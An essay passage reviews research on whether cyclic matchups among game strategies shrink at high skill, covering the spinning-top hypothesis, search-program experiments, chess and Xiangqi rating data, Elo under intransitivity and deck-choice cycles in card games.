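A search needs to remember many opponents only if the strategies it searches beat one another in cycles. If cycles became rarer among strong strategies, a search that started from competent play could work with a few opponents and would end near a single best strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that cycles do become rarer among strong strategies in most games people play for enjoyment. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and the width at each height is how much the strategies there beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends.

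Czarnecki and colleagues reason from what keeps people playing a game. Players want practice to help them win, so experienced players must usually beat beginners, which produces a ranking. Players also want a choice of styles that counter one another, which produces cycles. In their account, style matters less as players improve, until skill decides nearly every match. Cycles are also smaller among the weakest strategies, because very few strategies lose to all the others.

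### Cycles by agreement

Part of the argument is a theorem about how many cycles a game must contain. If each player can send the other n bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible, then any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) occurs somewhere in the game.

The proof builds the strategies directly:

1. Write down any table of results for 2ⁿ strategies and number the strategies.
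2. Each strategy uses its early moves to spell out its own number in a code that all of them share.
3. Once both numbers are known, each strategy looks up their result in the table.
4. The two then play a fixed sequence of moves that leads to that result.

A cycle of three strategies needs only enough moves to tell three numbers apart, or about 1.58 bits. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, so any possible table of results between 47 strategies can be produced by some set of tic-tac-toe strategies, including a table in which all 47 form a single cycle.

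For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues split the 19 × 19 board into two halves of 180 points and leave the centre empty. Each player fills one half, and the order in which they place their stones encodes the number of their strategy. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or plays in the centre and wins, depending on a table of which strategy beats which. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In a ten-minute game of StarCraft II, a player can encode at least 36,000 bits by making 60 tiny movements a second, without affecting the result.

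These strategies are artificial, since each one resigns whenever the table specifies a loss, which no one trying to win would do. The theorem therefore shows that long games can contain enormous cycles, but not that people trying to win will ever meet one. It also doesn't show that cycles shrink among the strongest strategies, so Czarnecki and colleagues use experiments to test that.

The theorem also gives only a minimum. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the first move settles the result, but it still has a cycle. Choosing a deck is the same kind of one-move game.

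### A thousand programs per game

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so the researchers had to sample them. They used eight board games, including tic-tac-toe, connect four, Hex and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. The players were standard search programs. Some looked zero to nine moves ahead, some ran 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games before each move, and some searched for ways to lose. Each setting came in 50 versions with different random seeds, which led to different choices whenever the search didn't settle the move. This gave 2,000 programs, typically reduced to about 1,000 by removing duplicates. Every pair played twice, with each program going first once.

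Czarnecki and colleagues then sorted the programs by Nash clustering, which groups the programs in the equilibrium mixture into a cluster, removes them, and repeats with the rest. In all eight games, the clusters were small among the weakest programs, larger in the middle and smaller again near the top.

They also tested how this shape affects training. They started a population with the weakest programs and, at each step, replaced its oldest member with the weakest available program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game. Above a critical size that differed between games, training reached the strongest program in almost every experiment.

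To see why there should be a critical population size, suppose for simplicity that every strategy in one layer beats everything in the layers below, and that each newcomer must beat every member of the population. The newcomer can't come from below the best layer already represented, and once the population holds that whole layer, the next newcomer has to come from a higher one. The population therefore needs to be about as large as the widest layer it passes through, so a search that starts above the widest layers can use a smaller population. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that this is why programs that first learn from human games, as AlphaStar did, start with an advantage.

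Several other games did not look like spinning tops. In Colonel Blotto with ten units and five fronts, the clusters kept growing as the plans got stronger. A good plan can be rearranged across the fronts in many ways, and a player who favours one arrangement is easy to beat, so strong players have to mix them all. Kuhn poker behaved much like Blotto. In the disc game, training kept cycling however large the population was.

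### Why the top might look narrow

The eight board games, which fit the pattern, involve no luck, and both players see everything. Such a game always has a strategy that at least breaks even against any opponent over two games with the first move swapped, so an unbeaten strategy exists even if weaker strategies form cycles. In Blotto, Kuhn poker and rock-paper-scissors, which don't fit the pattern, players hide something from each other, and no strategy is unbeaten unless players randomise.

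StarCraft II, the ninth game in the study, also produced a spinning top, even though it hides a lot of information from players. But its 900 strategies were the saved versions from AlphaStar's league, and each new version had trained to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the shape therefore describes the league more than the game. For example, the narrow bottom consists of early versions that all later versions had learned to beat.

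The choice of programs may also have helped create the shape. A program that looks only one move ahead plays mostly at random, so its 50 versions differ widely. A program that looks nine moves ahead can solve tic-tac-toe, so the seed affects its play much less. The strongest programs also all came from the same few search methods, and Cebra and Strang showed that similar competitors tend to form a ranking. A sample with several unrelated ways of playing well might have had a wider top.

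The same study also produced a spinning top from an invented game, in which each strategy had a strength drawn from a bell curve and every pairing had a random advantage or disadvantage added. The random part was just as large among strong strategies as among average ones. The middle was wide because most strategies were there, so each had many near-equals to form cycles with. A narrow top can therefore appear because strong strategies are scarce, even if they counter one another as much as average ones do.

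One of their examples avoids the sampling problem. Two players take turns with a bit that both can see. On each turn, a player can flip it, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its value, and a correct answer wins. With three turns each, this game has only 161 strategies, so the researchers could test them all. The clusters were again largest in the middle, with up to 40 strategies. But the researchers had designed the game to have this shape.

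Sizeable clusters remained among the strongest programs in 3 × 3 Go, which Czarnecki and colleagues take as a sign that even the best players need some variety. But a cluster can be large without containing a cycle. Their method picks the most evenly spread equilibrium, so ten perfect programs that always tie with one another would all be in the first cluster. They note that this choice may make the top clusters look larger than necessary.

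Full-size Go shows more clearly that stronger play need not remove cycles. Cebra and Strang point to programs trained to exploit superhuman Go programs. These programs beat their targets but lose to amateur humans. Since the superhuman programs easily beat amateurs, the three form a cycle that spans skill levels from amateur to far above the best humans. A perfect Go program would avoid this cycle, but even superhuman programs are far from perfect.

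### Chess and Xiangqi players

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess. They sampled 120,000 games a month from the website Lichess from 2013 to 2020, and added 2019 games from the older server FICS. They treated each narrow band of ratings as one strategy and used the average results between bands as the matchup table. In every year, both the clusters and the three-way cycles peaked at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. In simulated training on these tables, populations of 50 or more stopped cycling.

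Grouping players into rating bands makes this weak evidence about styles of play. Thousands of people with different openings and habits share a rating of 1500, and averaging their results hides any counters they have against one another. A cycle in this table means something like 1500s beating 1490s, 1490s beating 1480s, and 1480s beating 1500s, which is more likely to be noise. If bands are ten points apart, Elo predicts that the higher one wins 51.4% against its neighbour, and confirming an edge that small takes about 4,600 games. A year's sample of 1.44 million games is enough to do that for only about 310 pairs of bands, and even 50 bands make 1,225 pairs.

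Another problem is that when players from two rating bands had never met, the researchers filled the gap with the result that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions can't form a cycle. Very high and very low ratings have the fewest players and so the most gaps, which alone could make the cycles fade at both ends.

Even the ratings themselves are less solid than they look. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that when advantages don't add up along a chain, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. The Pokémon cycle from earlier shows how far this can go:

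| Pair that never meets | Elo's ranking of the three decks |
|---|---|
| Charizard and Dragapult | Charizard, Gardevoir, Dragapult |
| Charizard and Gardevoir | Gardevoir, Dragapult, Charizard |
| Gardevoir and Dragapult | Dragapult, Charizard, Gardevoir |

Each deck comes first under one schedule and last under another. Chess sites mostly pair players with similar ratings, so if chess has strong cycles, they also distort the scale that Sanjaya and colleagues used to measure skill.

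Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles explain why many players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700, because players there face many counter-strategies. But Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, which would crowd that range with or without cycles.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel treated each person as a strategy instead of using bands. Their data were 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern was a pure ranking. Professional StarCraft results were not as close to a ranking, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result fits the idea of a narrow top, but it can't show that the top is narrower than the middle, because the data contain no average players. Small cycles could also remain undetected, because 80 games still leave a margin of error of about 11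 percentage points per pair.

The evidence from Xiangqi is thinner. Li and colleagues applied the method of Sanjaya and colleagues, including the Elo predictions for missing results, to just over 10,000 games from an online platform. They also found that cycles were most common at middling ratings, but with 50 rating bands, the data would average only about eight games per pair of bands.

They also report a cycle among three versions of a program that learned Xiangqi by self-play, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games. If the pair with the 54% result played close to 100, an even matchup would produce a result at least that high about a quarter of the time, so that link in the cycle is doubtful.

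### Decks in expert hands

Findings about cycles in chess or Go don't carry over directly to decks. A Go player who sees a weakness in a plan can change the plan during the game, but a card player chooses a deck beforehand, without knowing the opponent's, and can't replace it by playing better. Even if neither player made mistakes, each matchup would still have a win rate set by the cards and the luck of the draw, and those win rates could form a cycle.

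Fewer mistakes can even make a cycle stronger. Suppose blunders decide half of all games between equally skilled players and help both sides equally often. A deck that would win 60% of well-played games then wins only 55% overall. When the players stop blundering, its edge over 50% doubles from 5 points to 10. If this happens in all three matchups of a cycle, the equilibrium mixture stays the same, but bringing the wrong deck lowers a player's chance of winning by twice as much.

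Mistakes usually hurt some decks more than others, so skill can create a cycle. In this example, deck C is so hard to play that weaker players lose 12 points with it in every matchup.

| Win rate (%) | Weaker players | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 60 |
| B against C | 72 | 60 |
| C against A | 48 | 60 |

Stronger play can create a cycle, as when A has no losing matchup among weaker players but every deck has one among experts. It can also remove a cycle. Suppose that among experts A beats B 65% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C. The decks then rank A, B, C. If weaker players' win rates with A are 10 points lower, A still beats B but loses to C, so the three decks form a cycle only among weaker players.

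A difference in skill between opponents can also hide a deck's advantage. Dragapult Dusknoir beats Charizard Noctowl 65.9% of the time. If skill and deck advantages multiply the odds, a Charizard player good enough to win 65.9% of even matchups against the same opponent would win half the time. This happens often in events where players' abilities vary widely. Skill gaps are smaller among the best players, so deck choice explains more of their results. Professional results include lopsided matchups, such as Landfall's win rate of about 63% against Izzet Prowess at the May 2026 Pro Tour.

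In the 2020 Hearthstone figures, deck win rates varied by rank. According to *Game Theory and Deck Choice*, Tempo Demon Hunter had the highest win rate in Diamond, but Highlander Hunter had a slightly higher one in Legend, the higher rank. Murloc Paladin had the fifth-highest win rate in Diamond but was not on the list of leading decks in Legend.

These changes may have happened because stronger players were better at beating Murloc Paladin, which would mean the matchups changed, or because they brought different decks. Murloc Paladin did very well against some decks and terribly against others, so its average would change a lot with the mix of opposing decks even if every matchup stayed the same.

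Separate matchup tables for the two ranks would distinguish these explanations, but the article merges the ranks into one table. There were enough games to analyze each rank separately. About a third of the 4.8 million games were in Legend, so two decks that each made up 3% of the field there would have met nearly 2,900 times. That would be enough to detect a difference of a little over two percentage points between the ranks in a single matchup's win rate.
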